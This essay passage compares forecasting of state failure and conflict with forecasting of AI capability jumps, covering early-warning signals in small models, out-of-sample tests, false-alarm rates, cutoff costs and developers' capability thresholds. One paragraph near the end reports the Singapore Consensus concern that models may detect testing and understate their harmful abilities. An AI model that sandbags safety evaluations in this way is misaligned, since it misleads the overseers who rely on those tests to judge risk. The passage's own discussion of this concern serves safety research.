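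It is unclear how much grokking matters for large models. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that in large-scale training, performance on new examples usually follows performance on the training data closely, and that researchers often have to produce grokking artificially. But *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2025) found a local version in OLMoE, a public 7-billion-parameter model. Loss on one group of texts levelled off, and related benchmark scores rose later, at different times for different subjects.

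OLMoE sends each word through a few of its many internal parts, called experts. Li and colleagues found that the routes for different texts grew more alike while loss stayed flat, and that this similarity correlated closely with later benchmark gains. They had only ten saved copies of one model and no failed runs for comparison, so they couldn't show how often the signal would be wrong.

### An experiment with deliberately blocked models

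Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, addressed that gap by building models that could never learn induction, a simple form of copying. A model that has read "Ada Lovelace" should predict "Lovelace" when it next reads "Ada". To do this, it first needs a component that looks back at the previous word. Howe used the formation of this component as the warning sign for induction.

The main experiment used 30 very small two-layer models that differed only in their random seed, trained on an invented language in which passages repeated. Howe recorded the step at which each model became clearly better at predicting repeated text, which ranged from 5,650 to 7,400. The warning sign came a median of 975 steps earlier, with about 15 percent of the run still to go, and the models showed it in almost exactly the order in which they learned to copy. An alarm based on training loss predicted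 that order equally well but came only 50 steps ahead, when the change was practically under way.

Howe's protocol allowed a false-alarm rate of at most 5 percent. To measure the rate, Howe trained 15 more models that couldn't learn induction. Ten saw the same language without any repetition, so they had nothing to copy, and five had only one layer, too few to learn induction. The first blind test added three more such models. None of these 18 set off the alarm.

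Howe fixed the whole rule in a public record before training the new models for the blind tests. The rule predicted that copying would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm.

| Test | What was new | Events inside the predicted interval | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment, second half | Random seeds | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| First blind test | Wider model, less repetition | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
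| Second blind test | A different invented language | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| Third blind test, revised rule | A different learning rate | 5 of 5 | 0 |

Howe had to revise the rule before the third test because halving the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the model, more than doubled the gap between the alarm and the ability's appearance. Across 80 runs, though, the alarm came about 84 percent of the way to that point. The revised rule multiplies the alarm step by 1.11 to 1.36, so after an alarm at step 5,000 it would predict that the ability will appear between steps 5,550 and 6,800.

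These are good results, but the task was fairly easy because all 30 models in the main experiment learned to copy within 1,750 steps of each other. Someone who knew the design and ignored the alarm could have guessed reasonably well when a model would learn. The alarm narrowed that range to 300 steps. The 18 blocked models are also too few to establish a false-alarm rate below 5 percent. With no false alarms in 18 tries, the true rate could still be about 15 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Howe would have needed 59 runs without a false alarm to rule out a rate above 5 percent.

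### Blocked models and stable countries

Howe's blocked models serve as controls, like the stable countries that the Task Force matched with each breakdown, and in some ways they are better. Goldstone and colleagues could match countries by region and year, but a case and its controls still differed in many other ways, whereas Howe could change one thing and leave the rest alone. Howe also knew that the blocked models would never gain the ability, while a stable country may have avoided civil war by luck. Finally, researchers can train more blocked models, but the number of stable countries in any past year is fixed.

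But a model with no chance of learning an ability may be too easy to tell apart from one that is about to learn it. The Task Force's choice of controls had a similar weakness, because officials mostly need help with the cases in between, such as a country with bitter factional politics that never quite breaks down.

Howe built something close to such a case. In a second kind of invented language, looking back at the previous word was useful in itself, so models developed the component that does this whether or not they could learn to copy. The original alarm went off in all ten blocked models. Howe had expected this and prepared a stricter rule that also required a slight improvement in copying at the same measurement. The stricter rule raised no false alarms in those ten models and gave a median lead of 1,900 steps. It worked because Howe knew why the first signal would fail, which forecasters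 will rarely know about an ability they have never seen develop.

Howe chose how many models to block, so the results don't show the precision a real warning would have. The same is true of the Task Force's case-control samples.

### From small models to the frontier

Howe also examined public models that others had trained. In three families, Pythia, OLMo and OLMo-2, the warning sign came before the ability. One saved version of OLMo-2 had the component but couldn't yet copy. This suggests that the order of events isn't peculiar to tiny models. Howe couldn't use these models to test the timing, because developers publish saved versions from widely spaced points in training and normally train each design only once.

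Copying is also very different from hacking. Researchers knew which component to watch because others had already worked out the mechanism behind induction. Nobody knows of an equivalent component for most dangerous abilities. Howe lists this as the first obstacle to using the method on frontier models, and also cites the lack of blocked runs at that scale and the risk that a change in training will disrupt the timing.

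Developers constantly change their training methods, so Howe's earlier work on grokking gives a reason to take that last danger seriously. In one set of experiments, the forecaster that best avoided false alarms gave a median warning of 10,400 steps under normal training but lost its lead when Howe changed the training method.

Even the simpler task of predicting loss from small models takes more care than most researchers have given it. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues fitted curves to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one with 268 million. When they tried only four combinations of training settings at each size, they could see no pattern. They needed 256 combinations to get an accurate curve. They are optimistic that developers can learn about design from small models, but warn that small errors grow when researchers extend the curve to larger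 ones. Their largest model was about 1,500 times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B.

Most of these methods also concern pretraining, while much recent progress has come from what developers do afterwards. An ability can also appear without further training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of models that suddenly improved at adding large numbers when users told them to work step by step. Ruan and colleagues could predict how much such prompting would help strong models from its effect on weak ones, but only because the technique already existed, whereas forecasters in 2023 had no trend from which to predict the reasoning models of 2024.

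The same report, published in February 2026, concluded that researchers disagreed about how unpredictable sudden leaps in ability are, and could not yet tell whether new prediction methods would make them easier to forecast. Howe's experiment came later and is the best evidence so far that an alarm can work when researchers understand how an ability forms. A developer could do the nearest equivalent for a frontier model by naming a dangerous ability and its warning sign before training begins, and publishing the forecast whether or not it comes true.

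## Testing forecasts on events not used to build them

Howe published an alarm rule before training the models that would test it. Goldstone and colleagues couldn't do this with countries, because the wars and coups in their data had already happened. Instead, they estimated their model's weights using only the earlier years, then checked how well it ranked countries in the later ones.

### The test on 1995 to 2004

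The researchers tested their four-variable model as if an analyst had been using it in 1994. They estimated the weights from their sample up to that year, ranked countries by estimated risk based on conditions in 1993, and checked which ones broke down in 1995. Then they added the 1995 data, estimated the weights again, and ranked countries for 1996 using conditions in 1994. They repeated this for each year up to 2004. They excluded very small countries, countries less than two years old, and countries already in an episode of instability, which left 1,246 country-years with 21 onsets of instability.

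Eighteen of the 21 onsets (86 percent) happened in countries that the model had ranked in the top fifth for risk two years earlier, and 14 of those were in the top tenth. Flagging a fifth of all countries at random would catch about four onsets on average.

The test was less independent than it looks. The researchers estimated the weights from earlier data, but they had already chosen the four variables and the regime categories by studying the whole period up to 2003, which included 17 of the 21 onsets. They identified the other four when they updated their records in 2006: Guinea in 2000, and Iran, Thailand and Yemen in 2004. The model had ranked three of these four in the top fifth. That is encouraging, but with only four cases the 95 percent interval for the hit rate runs from 19 to 99 percent.

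The test also used slightly more information than a real forecaster would have had. The weights for the 1996 forecast drew on onsets from 1995, which an analyst warning two years ahead could not have known about. This probably made little difference, because one more year adds only about two onsets.

### What happened in the next decade

In *The Future is a Moving Target* (2019), Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues applied the same method to the years 2005 to 2014. This time it predicted six of the 17 onsets. The misses included Egypt, Libya, Syria and Mali.

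| Period | Onsets caught | Hit rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–2004 | 18 of 21 | 86% | 64–97% |
| 2005–2014 | 6 of 17 | 35% | 14–62% |

Both hit rates are uncertain because there were so few onsets, but chance is a poor explanation for the fall. If the true hit rate had been the same in both decades, a gap this large would arise only about twice in a thousand times. The second result is also hard to distinguish from guessing, since flagging a fifth of countries at random would catch six or more of the 17 onsets about one time in ten. These calculations treat the onsets as independent, but the 2011 uprisings spread from one country to another, so the real uncertainty is somewhat greater.

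Bowlsby and colleagues found that those uprisings did not account for the whole decline. The uprisings were an obvious possible cause because they broke out in autocracies, and the model gives full autocracies the lowest risk of any regime type. But even without Egypt, Libya and Syria, the model would have caught only six of 14 onsets, or 43 percent, half its earlier rate. Mali had an elected government until soldiers overthrew it in 2012.

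To see when the model had worked well, the researchers used a rolling AUROC. They calculated it for one stretch of years, then moved the window forward and calculated it again. A single figure for the whole record can hide large changes, since a model that scores 0.9 in one decade and 0.6 in the next might look like a steady 0.75. The rolling figures varied a great deal and peaked in 1995 to 2004, the decade Goldstone and colleagues had used for their test. That decade was the natural choice because it was the most recent they had, and there is no sign that they picked it because the model did well in it.

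Some decline was expected, because the researchers had chosen their variables using data on onsets up to 2003. But they had that advantage for every decade since 1955, so it can't explain why the model did so much better in one decade than in the others. Bowlsby and colleagues conclude that the causes of instability change over time. They found similar problems in Chenoweth and Ulfelder's model of nonviolent uprisings and in a 2013 model by Håvard Hegre's team, which forecast whether armed conflicts would begin or continue, so the Task Force's particular variables are unlikely to be the problem. These results also weaken the case for treating good forecasts as proof of a theory. Factional politics, for example, may have been very dangerous in the 1990s without being a permanent cause of state failure.

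An office relying on the 86 percent figure would have needed several years to find out that it no longer held. At 17 onsets a decade, five onsets take about three years. If the model caught only two of those five, the office would have good reason to doubt the figure, because a model with a true hit rate of 86 percent would catch two or fewer only about 2 percent of the time.

Forecasters can partly protect themselves by discarding old data. Baillie, Howe and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable models for forecasting the emergence of political instability*, trained their models only on the 25 years before each forecast. They used three predictors: regime type, infant mortality and the number of years since a country's last episode of instability. They chose the predictors using one set of forecast dates and tested them on another, which avoids the main weakness of the 2010 test. But a shorter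 training period leaves fewer events to learn from. Their data contained 109 onsets over 42 years, so a 25-year period would hold about 65.

They also dropped state-led discrimination, one of the four variables in the 2010 model, because nobody had updated the data since 2009. Without current data, nobody could use the original model for new forecasts, however accurate it might have been.

### Significance and leakage

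Many forecasting models were never tested, even imperfectly, on data not used to build them. Of the eight earlier models that Baillie and colleagues list, three had no such test, including the Task Force's own first model and Fearon and Laitin's civil war model.

Researchers often relied on statistical significance, which measures how unlikely a pattern would be by chance alone, instead of testing forecasts on new events. Ward, Greenhill and Bakke argued in *The perils of policy by p-value* (2010) that large studies of conflict had produced many statistically significant results but little accurate guidance about where war would start. Policy advice still tended to rest on those results.

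Suppose, for example, that researchers study 10,000 country-years, half of them in mountainous countries. War begins in 2.5 percent of the mountainous country-years and 1.5 percent of the others, or 125 onsets against 75. A gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times, so the result is highly significant. But nearly half of the country-years in which no war began are mountainous too. A forecaster who ranked countries by terrain would get an AUROC of 0.56, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Collecting more data would make the result more significant but would not improve the forecasts.

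Another danger is leakage, in which information about the test cases gets into the training data. This can easily happen by accident. A researcher who splits country-years at random may train a model on Liberia in 1998 and 2000, then test it on Liberia in 1999. A researcher may also fill in missing values before setting the test cases aside, so that the estimates draw on those cases. Flexible machine-learning models readily pick up this information. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science*, re-examined studies in which complex models seemed to forecast civil war far better than logistic regression. After they corrected the errors, the complex models were not substantially better.

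### Forecasts lodged before the event

The surest way to prevent leakage is to collect the forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes. The team behind VIEWS, the monthly conflict forecasting system, did this in a public contest. Thirteen teams had until 23 June 2024 to submit final forecasts for each month from July 2024 to June 2025, using data up to April 2024. Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024) published the entrants' methods in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* so that nobody could change them unnoticed.

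The teams had to forecast the number of deaths in conflicts that involve a state, for whole countries and for squares about 55 kilometres wide in Africa and the Middle East. For each place and month, they could submit up to 1,000 possible death tolls, with a wider spread showing more uncertainty. This is more useful than a single number because a 1 percent chance of 120 deaths has about the same average as a near-certainty of one death, but an aid agency would prepare for them very differently.

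One year of results is a small sample, so the organisers also asked for forecasts for each year from 2018 to 2023. The outcomes for those years were already known, and teams could use them. According to Hegre and colleagues, one team chose how many past observations its model used for each country by minimising its error on the test set. Its scores for those years would then overstate its accuracy at forecasting events that had not yet happened.

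Simple forecasts are hard to beat. In an earlier VIEWS contest to predict changes in the number of deaths, most entries did worse than a forecast of no change. PRIO reported that as of February 2025, with several months of the new contest still to run, Conflictology was leading for both countries and squares. Conflictology is the organisers' own benchmark, based on a place's recent history of conflict.

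Machine-learning models from a team in Munich were the runners-up for the small squares. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2026) reports that for the years 2018 to 2023 these models beat benchmarks based on past conflict almost every time, but by tiny margins. The team argues that the margins understate the improvement. Fewer than 0.4 percent of the square-months in their training data had any deaths, so any forecast close to zero gets an excellent score nearly everywhere. Their simulations suggested that small differences in score can reflect large differences in forecast quality. When they compared only the countries and years with some violence, their models clearly beat the benchmarks.

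Conflictology's lead may therefore come partly from places where no fighting occurred. It would also be of little use for the Task Force's question, which was about countries that had been stable, because it would forecast more peace for any country with a peaceful recent history. Hegre and colleagues acknowledge that even sophisticated models tend to fail to predict fighting in previously quiet places.

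The contest ended in 2025. According to PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), the VIEWS team has since been providing data and technical help for a similar contest run by Canada's defence department and armed forces.

### How well people have forecast AI progress

AI forecasters have a much shorter record, but some have also published forecasts before the events. Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by the AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter about AI, and Epoch AI compared their median answers with what happened. Most respondents had worked on or studied AI, though usually for no more than five years, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Five of the questions asked what the best score on a benchmark would be at the end of the year. The last column below shows the predicted gain as a share of the actual gain.

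| Benchmark | Start | Median forecast | Result | Share of gain predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 96% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 177% |

On all five, the median forecast was closer than a forecast of no change, which most entries in the earlier VIEWS contest had failed to beat. Beating that forecast is easy in AI, where scores nearly always rise. The existing trend would be a fairer comparison. On Cybench, the forecast was 20 points too low, and forecasters might have done better by following the trend. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations they gave and found that some had ignored the trend because the test seemed hard, while others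 expected companies to keep quiet about high hacking scores to avoid scrutiny.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave a 60 percent chance of a higher rating for hacking, 65 percent for autonomy, and 30 percent for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three rose. A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where 0 is perfect and someone who always gives 50 percent gets 0.25:

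(0.40² + 0.35² + 0.70²) / 3 ≈ 0.26

By this measure the forecasters did slightly worse than a coin toss, although three ratings from one company are too few to judge their skill well. A fourth question, on persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI removed the category from its framework. Forecasters who rely on a developer's own ratings risk having the developer redefine the event.

The people surveyed also underestimated revenue by nearly half. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. Epoch AI puts the correct one at about $6.4 billion, but even tripling that would have given only $19.2 billion.

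*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025, erred in the other direction. In the scenario, AI automates its own development and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. Its publisher, the AI Futures Project, graded the first year in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It divided actual progress on each measure by the progress in the scenario and found that overall progress was about 65 percent as fast as predicted. On SWE-bench Verified, for instance, it had expected scores to rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but the best model reached only 74.5 percent.

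That 65 percent depends on how the graders combined the measures. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so they averaged within each category first. Counting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84. The grade for METR's time horizon was even less certain. Progress was slightly ahead of one projection from the group's model but only 66 percent as fast as the one in the published graph, which contained an error. Grading a scenario is much harder than checking whether a country had a civil war.

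Forecasts for 2026 went out of date faster. Cotra had come third in the AI Digest survey, yet by March 2026 Cotra's January forecast for the time horizon looked too low. In the same January post, Cotra had given AI an 80 percent chance of doing each of five easier tasks by the end of the year and a 20 percent chance of doing each of five harder ones. Cotra's blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), reviewed the ten tasks in August with the help of two AI models. AI systems had finished a Pokémon game, solved every problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and probably made a simple visual novel. They had found proofs good enough for a top journal, but it was doubtful whether they could write the papers without help. Nobody had reported an AI that planned a whole wedding.

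If the probabilities were right, AI should complete about five of the ten tasks by the end of December. By the middle of August it had done three or four, depending on whether the mathematics counts without the paper. Cotra judged that milestones were arriving 30 to 50 percent faster than expected, with mathematics well ahead and video and logistics roughly on schedule. This record is respectable, given that several colleagues had told Cotra in January that the forecasts were probably too optimistic about AI.

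### Are AI trends as likely to break?

AI forecasts are probably more vulnerable to sudden change than the Task Force's were. The 2010 model ranked countries, so its list of the most fragile states could stay accurate even if the number of wars doubled everywhere. It failed when the link between a country's conditions and its risk changed. Most AI forecasters extend past trends, so their forecasts go wrong whenever the pace of progress changes. That pace appears to have increased at least twice in about two years, first when reasoning models arrived in 2024 and again at Anthropic in late 2025.

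The links between conditions and outcomes can also change in AI. A forecast based on training compute would have missed Anthropic's acceleration, much as the Task Force's model missed the collapse of autocracies.

The 65 percent grade for *AI 2027* shows how quickly such a break can undermine an estimate. The AI Futures Project calculated that if progress continued at that pace, the scenario's final stage would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or from mid-2028 to mid-2030 if growth in computing power and staff slowed as expected. But METR later dated the start of faster progress at Anthropic to October 2025, so the last months of the year that the graders averaged over may already have followed a different trend.

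The record is still too short to show how often AI trends break. Systematic AI forecasts cover about two years, whereas Bowlsby and colleagues could compare one decade with another. The five benchmarks in the survey also aren't five independent tests, since a model that does well on one usually does well on the others. But AI forecasters learn of their mistakes sooner, because new models appear every few months, while an office tracking state failure might wait three years for five onsets.

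A forecasting contest like the one VIEWS ran would suit AI well, with a continuation of the existing trend as the benchmark. The benchmark would probably be the most accurate forecast in most months, as a forecast of no change is in war, because big jumps are rare. To find out whether anyone can foresee jumps, the organisers would have to look separately at the months when one occurred, as Mittermaier and colleagues did with violence. They could not rank the entrants on those months alone, because an entrant who predicted a jump every month would come first.

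## False alarms and where to set the threshold

The Task Force's model put 18 of the 21 onsets between 1995 and 2004 in the top fifth of countries for risk. An official reading those forecasts would also have wanted to know how many countries in the top fifth stayed stable. Goldstone and colleagues published the full count, in which each country appears once for every year:

| | Onset two years later | Stayed stable | Total |
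|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (top fifth) | 18 | 233 | 251 |
| Not flagged | 3 | 992 | 995 |
| Total | 21 | 1,225 | 1,246 |

The model classified 86 percent of the onsets and 81 percent of the stable country-years correctly, consistent with the article's claim of "over 80% accuracy". But an onset followed only 18 of the 251 flags, so the precision was 7 percent, or about 13 false alarms for each correct warning. A forecaster who never issued a warning would have classified 98 percent of the country-years correctly.

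### Why most of the warnings were false

There were 58 stable country-years for every onset, and the model wrongly flagged about a fifth of them. Bayes' rule gives the precision that results:

precision = (h × b) / (h × b + f × (1 − b))

Here h is the hit rate (18/21, or 0.857), b is the base rate (21/1,246, or 0.0169), and f is the false-alarm rate, the share of stable cases that the model flagged (233/1,225, or 0.190). The numerator is 0.0145 and the denominator is 0.201, so the precision is 0.072, or about 7 percent. Precision is this low mainly because onsets are rare. If onsets had followed half of all country-years, the same hit rate and false-alarm rate would have given a precision of 82 percent.

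The flags were still informative. A flagged country had an estimated 7.2 percent chance of an onset, compared with 1.7 percent for all countries and 0.3 percent for those outside the top fifth. Officials could therefore trust the absence of a flag more than a flag, at least until the following decade, when the model missed 11 of 17 onsets.

Even a much better model could give more false alarms than correct warnings. *Making a Case for (Imperfect) Statistical Modeling* (Ulfelder, 2011) imagines 150 countries with five new civil wars a year, and a model that correctly classifies 95 percent of the countries where war begins and 95 percent of those where it doesn't. The model would flag 12 countries, seven of which would stay at peace. Ulfelder, who had been the Task Force's research director, did not expect to see a model that good in his lifetime. At the lower base rate of 1995 to 2004, only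 about 25 percent of such a model's warnings would have been correct.

Changing the statistical technique doesn't solve the problem either. The Monkey Cage (2012), a political science blog, quoted Ulfelder's summary of a tournament between forecasting methods. Given the same data and theory, most methods produced similar forecasts. They separated high-risk countries from low-risk ones well, "but none was very precise".

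Forecasters do better when the event is more common. The World Resources Institute's *Conflict Forecast* (2024) states that half of its conflict predictions are false positives, a far better record than one correct warning in 14. But it forecasts any conflict with at least ten deaths in the next 12 months, including conflicts already under way, so it has many more events to predict. *Prediction of Intrastate Conflict Using State Structural Factors and Events Data* (2015) describes a model of crises in 25 countries, which had a base rate of about 6 percent. The model was usually more than 90 percent accurate, but even at that base rate its precision and hit rate were too low for practical use.

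### Moving the cutoff

Goldstone and colleagues list where each of the 21 onsets stood in the rankings, so it is possible to work out roughly what other cutoffs would have done:

| Countries flagged | Country-years flagged | Onsets caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top tenth | about 125 | 14 | about 111 | 11% |
| Top fifth | 251 | 18 | 233 | 7% |
| Top two fifths | about 498 | 19 | about 479 | 4% |
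| Top three fifths | about 748 | 21 | about 727 | 3% |

An office that watched only the top tenth would have had about 12 countries on its list each year instead of 25, and would have missed seven onsets in the decade instead of three. Extending the list from the top tenth to the top fifth would have caught those four onsets but added about 122 false alarms, or about 30 for each onset, a much higher ratio than in the top tenth. Extending it again to the top two fifths would have caught one more onset and added nearly 250 false alarms.

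When they built the model, Goldstone and colleagues chose the cutoff that brought the percentage of onsets missed as close as possible to the percentage of stable countries wrongly flagged. They did this to avoid an arbitrary choice, and it also lets researchers compare two models without arguing about whether one simply issues more warnings. In the later test, the top fifth came fairly close to this balance, with error rates of 14 and 19 percent.

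The article's explanation of this rule is confusing, however, because it defines the percentage of false positives as the share of flagged countries that stay stable, but the percentages it reports are based on the share of stable countries that the model flagged. In the later test, 93 percent of flagged countries stayed stable, while the model flagged 19 percent of stable countries. A reader who applied the article's definition to the 19 percent figure would think that about four in five warnings came true.

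Equal percentages also represent very different numbers of cases. One percent of the onsets in the test is about a fifth of an onset, while one percent of the stable country-years is 12 false alarms. Whether an official should accept that trade-off depends on how much worse it is to miss a war than to prepare for one that never comes, and the balancing rule doesn't account for that difference.

### The costs behind a cutoff

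Suppose that missing an onset is C times as costly as a false alarm, and that a country has a probability p of an onset. Not flagging it has an expected cost of p × C, and flagging it has an expected cost of 1 − p. Flagging is therefore the better choice if

p > 1 / (1 + C)

Forecasters should flag countries with a risk above 25 percent if a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, and above 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad.

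The same formula can be used to find the ratio that an existing cutoff implies. The early Task Force used cutoffs of 26 and later 25 percent, and King and Zeng suggest that it may have intended to treat a miss as three times as bad as a false alarm. But its inflated probabilities made the real cutoff about 1.6 percent, which implies that a miss is 60 times as bad. A statistical error may therefore have raised the ratio by a factor of 20 without anyone deciding to raise it. King and Zeng add that people living in a country at risk might think even 60 too low. They propose asking policymakers what ratio they would choose.

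Kennedy (2015), in *Making useful conflict predictions*, calculated that the Task Force's later cutoff implies that an unnecessary intervention is about 7.7 percent as bad as failing to intervene when a state is about to fail, which makes a miss about 13 times as bad. The 2010 table gives the same ratio, since 18 hits divided by 233 false alarms is 7.7 percent. At that ratio, the benefit of the hits just offsets the harm of the false alarms.

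But an official who accepted the 13-to-1 ratio should have flagged only the top tenth of countries. If each false alarm does one unit of harm and each hit prevents 13, flagging the top tenth prevented 182 units and caused 111. Flagging the next tenth prevented 52 and caused 122, which erased nearly all of the gain. Flagging the top fifth makes sense only for someone who thinks a miss is at least 30 times as bad as a false alarm. That figure is rough because the second tenth had only four onsets, and the true risk in those countries could have been anywhere from about 1 to 8 percent.

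These sums assume that acting on a correct warning prevents the whole loss. Mueller and Rauh (2021), in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, allow for action that often fails. If an intervention costs I, works with probability e and prevents damage D when it does, it is worthwhile when

p > I / (e × D)

Fewer warnings are worth acting on when interventions are less likely to work. Mueller and Rauh assumed that an intervention costs $1 billion and that an outbreak of conflict does $100 billion of damage. If interventions work a quarter of the time, the formula gives a cutoff of 4 percent. If they work one time in 20, it gives 20 percent. When Mueller and Rauh tried different cutoffs on real monthly forecasts, the ones with the lowest cost were 4.7 percent and about 20 percent. These would have led to about 25 and ten interventions a month, respectively.

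Their estimate that effective interventions would save $13 trillion is much less believable. They count an outbreak whenever deaths from armed conflict resume after a single month or more without any. Their data contain 2,112 such outbreaks, which at $100 billion each would have cost $211 trillion. The number of interventions depends on the $100 billion figure, although the link between effectiveness and the cutoff doesn't. If a typical outbreak did $10 billion of damage, both cutoffs would be ten times higher, and no forecast could justify the less effective intervention.

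Forecasters of financial crises also have to choose a warning threshold. The 2015 paper *Optimizing policymakers' loss functions in crisis prediction* sets it by how willing policymakers are to give a false alarm rather than miss a crisis, instead of searching past data for the threshold that would have worked best. This made the thresholds more stable, and the forecasts did as well or better on new data. The approach should suit AI, where there are too few past capability jumps to search.

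### When a flagged country stays calm

Officials who prepare for a crisis that doesn't come may conclude that the forecasters were wrong. Sometimes the preparations prevented it. But even if nobody acts, a country with an 11 percent risk of crisis should avoid one about eight times out of nine.

Some forecasters avoid the problem by publishing probabilities instead of yes-or-no predictions. The Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for Intrastate Mass Killing 2024–25* (2024), from the US Holocaust Memorial Museum and Dartmouth College, ranks 168 countries by their risk of a new mass killing within two years. Only four had a risk above 10 percent. The project asks policymakers to consider whether they are paying enough attention to each of the top 30. In tests on past data, the top 30 included about two in three of the countries that later had a new mass killing. Since about two countries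 a year have one, only around 5 percent of the top 30 would be expected to have one in a given year.

A year later, the project ranked India fourth, with a 7.5 percent risk of a mass killing before the end of 2026, according to The Wire's *India Among Top Countries at Risk of Mass Atrocities*. If no mass killing happens by then, that will be the outcome the project considered by far the most likely. India still ranked high because most countries have a much lower risk.

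This defence could excuse any failed forecast, so forecasters need to show that it holds for their flagged countries as a group. The 2010 test gives it some support. Onsets followed 11 percent of country-years in the top tenth, 3 percent in the second tenth, and none of the roughly 500 in the bottom two fifths. If the flags had been unrelated to risk, the three groups would have had similar rates.

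It also helps to follow flagged countries for longer. The 2010 table counts a flag as false even if the onset came just a year later than forecast. In a separate analysis based on their case-control samples, Goldstone and colleagues estimated that almost half of the countries entering the top tenth had an onset within five years, and nearly 70 percent within ten. An 11 percent risk repeated every year would produce almost the same figures, 44 and 69 percent. Many of the false alarms were therefore probably just early. That is a good reason to keep watching a flagged country, but it may be little help to an official who has spent nine years sending aid or diplomats to a country that has not had an onset.

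### The same sums for AI

No forecaster has shown that they can predict AI capability jumps as well as the Task Force's model predicted onsets in its best decade. Suppose, though, that one could. In an invented year, companies release 40 frontier models, and two of them are jumps. With a hit rate of 86 percent and a false-alarm rate of 19 percent, the forecaster would on average give 1.7 correct alarms and 7.2 false ones, for a precision of about 19 percent. The table shows how this changes with the number of jumps:

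| Jumps among 40 releases | Base rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.25% | 0.4 | 7.5 | 5% |
| 1 | 2.5% | 0.9 | 7.4 | 10% |
| 2 | 5% | 1.7 | 7.2 | 19% |
| 4 | 10% | 3.4 | 6.8 | 33% |
| 8 | 20% | 6.9 | 6.1 | 53% |

The forecaster is equally skilled in every row. Precision rises from 5 to 53 percent only because jumps become more common, while the number of false alarms hardly changes. A forecaster could therefore raise their precision without becoming more skilled by defining a jump more loosely. Anyone comparing two AI warning systems would need to check that both define a jump the same way.

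The real base rate is very uncertain. At the earlier rough estimate of two jumps every three years, 40 releases a year would give a base rate of 1.7 percent, the same as for countries, and the precision would again be 7 percent. But that estimate is based on a single jump, and its 95 percent interval allows a precision from 0.2 to 32 percent, so forecasters can't promise officials a particular precision.

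Nine alarms a year would be few enough for a government institute to examine every flagged model closely. Persuading companies to delay nine models would be much harder when the forecaster expects seven of the alarms to be false.

### The alarms AI developers use

For their own alarms, developers mostly test a model and compare the result with a capability threshold set in advance, rather than estimating the chance of a jump. For example, Anthropic's 2025 safety policy had a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

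*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the organisation SaferAI, reviews the safety frameworks of this kind that twelve companies had published and sets out how such an alarm should work. The developer first decides what probability and severity of harm it will accept. It then chooses a key risk indicator, such as a score on a test of hacking ability, and a key control indicator, such as the share of attacks that its safeguards stop. If the risk indicator reaches a stated level, the control indicator must reach a stated level too. If the developer can't make its safeguards meet that level, it should pause development or release.

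The developer also has to decide whether to raise the alarm only after a model has demonstrated a dangerous ability or whenever tests fail to rule the ability out. Waiting for a demonstration leads to fewer false alarms but more misses, as does raising the cutoff on a list of countries ranked by risk.

Ruling out an ability is difficult even for a simple task. If a model fails at an attack 20 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Testers would need about 300 failures in a row to rule out a rate above 1 percent. Even a 1 percent rate might be enough for an attacker who can try thousands of times. Better instructions or extra training might also bring out an ability that the testers missed.

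More attempts won't help if the model is hiding what it can do. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, calls for tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested and may understate its harmful abilities. It describes abilities and behaviour that undermine human control as a major challenge to safety testing in practice. Such abilities and behaviour would lower an alarm's hit rate without showing in the scores, so a developer might wrongly think it had ruled out an ability.

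### Alert thresholds and safety margins

Google DeepMind's framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. DeepMind also runs early-warning evaluations with a lower alert threshold, meant to signal that a model might reach a critical level before the next round of tests.

In spring 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for hacking but not the critical level, and that a revised model might reach that level within months. In November it reported that the next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, had not reached it either. One case is not enough to call the warning a false alarm, since Google had said only that reaching the critical level was possible. If Google had attached a probability to each alert, outsiders could eventually compare those probabilities with outcomes across many alerts, as they can with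 forecasts of state failure.

The gap between the alert and the dangerous level is a safety margin, which Stelling and colleagues recommend because dangerous abilities may arrive unexpectedly. Before Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's leading models gained about 13.6 points a year on the company's capability index. At that rate, a developer that tested every three months would need a margin of 3.4 points to allow for ordinary progress between tests. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the trend. To cover a jump of that size as well, the developer would need a margin of 9.2 points, or about eight months of ordinary progress.

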